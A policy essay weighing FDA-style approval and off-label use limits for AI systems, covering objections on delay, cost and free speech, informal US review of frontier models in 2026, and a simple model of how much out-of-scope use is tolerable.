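Critics argue that an AI agency would cause deaths by delaying useful products. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Out of Control, gives the example of propranolol. The FDA approved this heart drug in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. According to the article, the agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to propranolol and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

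The delay over the added uses would have been worse if doctors had been confined to the label. From 1968 they could lawfully prescribe propranolol for angina, although the label did not yet include that use. Users of an AI system with a strict technical limit would have no such way around a slow regulator, so the objection about delay applies even more strongly to narrow approval with effective use limits than to the FDA.

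The article also contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. This comparison overstates how much of the time is due to the regulator, because the drug figure includes the original research. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision. Still, even a six-month review would take up half the life of a model that lasted a year.

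Large companies can cope with such delays more easily than start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Hinton put the cost of satisfying the FDA at around a billion dollars and said that AI should face at least such a requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high costs could favour existing companies and suggests lighter requirements for small developers with few users. Lighter requirements would help competition, but a small developer's model could still be dangerous.

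The free-speech objection, made in the newsletter article, is that requiring approval for chatbots looks like an unconstitutional *prior restraint* because chatbots produce speech. A prior restraint stops speech before it occurs, and the First Amendment rarely allows the government to impose one.

This argument is strongest against requiring approval for a general chatbot and weaker against requiring it for software that steers a car or reads an X-ray. It also differs from the dispute in *Caronia* and *Facteau*, which concerned what sellers could say about their products. An AI agency might face both disputes, because it would have to approve systems that produce speech and then judge their intended uses partly from advertisements. To reduce the constitutional difficulty, AI Now Institute suggests controlling the sale of AI products instead of their marketing. That might settle the argument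 about advertisements, but a company could still object to needing permission to sell a system that produces speech.

### Approval without an agency

The United States passed no law requiring approval in 2026, but Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then played down his remarks.

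The government's evaluation of advanced models was officially voluntary, but in a July 2026 commentary the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "a licensing system in disguise". When Anthropic decided to expand access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said it had to shut the models down because the order was so complex to enforce. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026).

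Cato also dislikes FDA-style approval, but considers this informal system worse in some ways. The FDA follows an established process and must give technical reasons linked to specific risks. Cato complains that in Anthropic's case there was no public standard for a safe model and the government relied on verbal evidence to justify its controls. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. A company in that position can't know in advance which tests to run, so it loses one of the main benefits of formal approval.

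By late July the White House was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework would cover and whether it would really be voluntary.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, described another possible regulator, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could draw on the industry's expertise, but the fentanyl programme shows the risk of leaving enforcement to the industry. The manufacturers who ran that programme removed no doctors for inappropriate prescribing.

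### What makes AI easier to control than a drug

A company that hosts an AI system can check each request and refuse those outside the approved purpose. Evidence from drugs suggests that such checks can work. iPLEDGE, the programme that restricts access to isotretinoin, confirmed very few cases of pharmacists dispensing the drug without the programme's authorisation number. Some cars similarly let drivers switch on hands-free driving only on mapped roads.

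A check works only if the system can verify the fact it depends on. An X-ray file normally includes the patient's date of birth, so software approved for adults could automatically reject a child's X-ray. But software that sorts brain scans by urgency can't tell whether a radiologist is neglecting the scans it didn't flag. A language model that has to judge whether a request is within scope may get it wrong, as many open models did in the 2025 tests. Limits based on who the user is can also be hard to apply, as Anthropic found when the government told it to exclude foreigners.

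An AI company can also see what people ask its hosted system to do, so it could count out-of-scope requests in its own records. It might misread some of them, since users can lie about their purpose and a request may come through another company's app with little context. Drug companies usually know much less about what their products are used for, because a prescription rarely names the disease.

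A company that sees misuse may not act on it, because out-of-scope use may earn it money. Carpenter and Ezell note that AI developers also have reasons to withhold information about their models. A regulator would therefore probably need the power to demand usage records, with protection for users' privacy.

Hosted systems are also easy to change or withdraw, whereas a drug company cannot weaken a pill a patient already has, or make it work for one disease and not another. Anthropic's shutdown stopped approved uses as well as unapproved ones, which is a drawback of enforcing a use limit by withdrawal. When Fable returned, it had new restrictions and passed requests to weaker models more often, according to the Cato Institute.

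### What makes AI harder to control

Patients generally need a doctor to prescribe an off-label drug, but anyone can open a chatbot. Carpenter and Ezell regard licensed prescribers and malpractice suits as an important part of the system around the FDA, and they see only early equivalents for AI. The AI Now Institute adds that doctors and insurers act as a "second line of defense" by refusing to recommend or pay for products they consider unhelpful. Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, wanted developers of medical algorithms to disclose more information so that hospitals and insurers could provide the same check on AI. This could work for software that a hospital buys, but people can use a free chatbot without a hospital approving it or an insurer paying for it.

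It is unclear how much protection professionals provide. Most prescriptions in the Quebec study by Eguale and colleagues were on-label, but that may be more because labels cover common illnesses than because doctors hold back. Doctors often prescribe off-label without strong evidence, though untrained users might well do worse.

Off-label use of an AI system may also affect a third person who has no choice about it. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the organisation that uses an AI system from the people it uses the system on. A patient can usually refuse an off-label drug, but a job applicant may not know that an employer is ranking candidates with a tool approved only for drafting letters.

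General abilities create a different problem. A heart drug may turn out to prevent migraines, but a general AI model may be able to do tasks as unrelated as writing letters and writing a computer virus. What doctors know about a drug's doses and side effects also remains useful off-label. The evidence on AI is mixed even for uses close to the approved one, such as reading children's X-rays with Lunit's program for adults, and it doesn't cover a general model that moves from writing letters to giving medical advice.

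Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot take back every copy, and those copies can be used indefinitely. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the websites that host such models to remove dangerous ones, which would slow their spread but leave existing copies in use. A drug company can ask pharmacies to return unsold boxes, and patients eventually run out of the pills they already have.

Finally, users can easily replace one AI system with another. Doctors also switch drugs, as they did when some American hospitals limited sales visits, but each replacement drug had passed an FDA review for some use and still required a prescription. An unrestricted chatbot may not have passed any review. Participants in the British regulator's 2026 workshop foresaw this problem but did not measure it.

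### How much out-of-scope use is too much?

The overall danger of a product depends on how often people use it outside its approved purpose and how much more dangerous that use is. If *q* is the share of use outside the purpose, then:

total harm rate = (1 − *q*) × inside rate + *q* × outside rate

In the Quebec study, 11.8% of prescriptions were off-label. There were 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 person-months of on-label use and 19.7 per 10,000 of off-label use. The formula gives 0.882 × 12.5 + 0.118 × 19.7, or about 13.35, compared with an observed rate of 13.2. The two differ slightly because 11.8% is the share of prescriptions, not of treatment time. They would match if off-label use made up just under 10% of treatment time.

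Off-label use added little to the overall rate of harm, partly because it was uncommon and partly because it was less than twice as dangerous as on-label use. If, hypothetically, the rate for out-of-scope use were ten times the in-scope rate and its share of use were still 11.8%, the overall rate would be 25.8, about double the in-scope rate, and 57% of the harm would come from out-of-scope use.

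The table shows how much out-of-scope use is acceptable at different levels of danger. The last column is based on the assumption, also invented, that a regulator will accept a total up to 10% above the inside rate.

| Outside rate divided by inside rate | Total divided by inside rate, if *q* is 11.8% | Largest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 (Quebec) | 1.07 | 17% |
| 10 (invented) | 2.06 | 1.1% |
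| 100 (invented) | 12.7 | 0.1% |

A developer who tests only the approved use will not know which row applies, because finding the rate for other uses requires testing them. But the exact rate matters less when the use limit is very strict. If only one use in 1,000 is out of scope, that use can be about 100 times as dangerous as an approved one before the total rises by 10%.

The savings from narrow testing also depend on use staying within the limit. In the earlier example, a general model has 400 combinations of task, setting and user. If each costs $1 million to test, a developer who tests only one saves $399 million. But if 11.8% of use falls outside that combination and is ten times as dangerous, the overall rate of harm will be about twice the rate in the test report, and the developer will have saved money partly by exposing people to that extra harm.

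A developer could recover most of the benefit by using its usage records to decide which unapproved uses to test. Suppose three unapproved uses account for two-thirds of all out-of-scope use, and the developer tests them and makes them as safe as the approved one. Testing would cost $4 million instead of $1 million, still far less than $400 million, and the total would fall from 2.06 to 1.35 times the inside rate. The developer of a hosted system could find those uses in its records, but the developer of a model with released weights might have to guess.

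These calculations treat every harm as equally serious. That is reasonable when comparing similar side effects, but not when one out-of-scope use could help someone attack a power grid. For harms that severe, a regulator would need to know the worst plausible outcome as well as the average rate of harm.

The formula also assumes that users blocked by a limit do nothing dangerous instead. Suppose the inside rate is 1, the outside rate is 10, and blocked users can switch to an unrestricted model with a rate of 15. Without a limit, the total is 2.06. If half the blocked users switch and the rest give up, the total falls to 1.77. If all switch, it rises to 2.65, even though the restricted product has become safer. With these figures, the limit reduces total harm only if fewer than two-thirds of blocked users switch.
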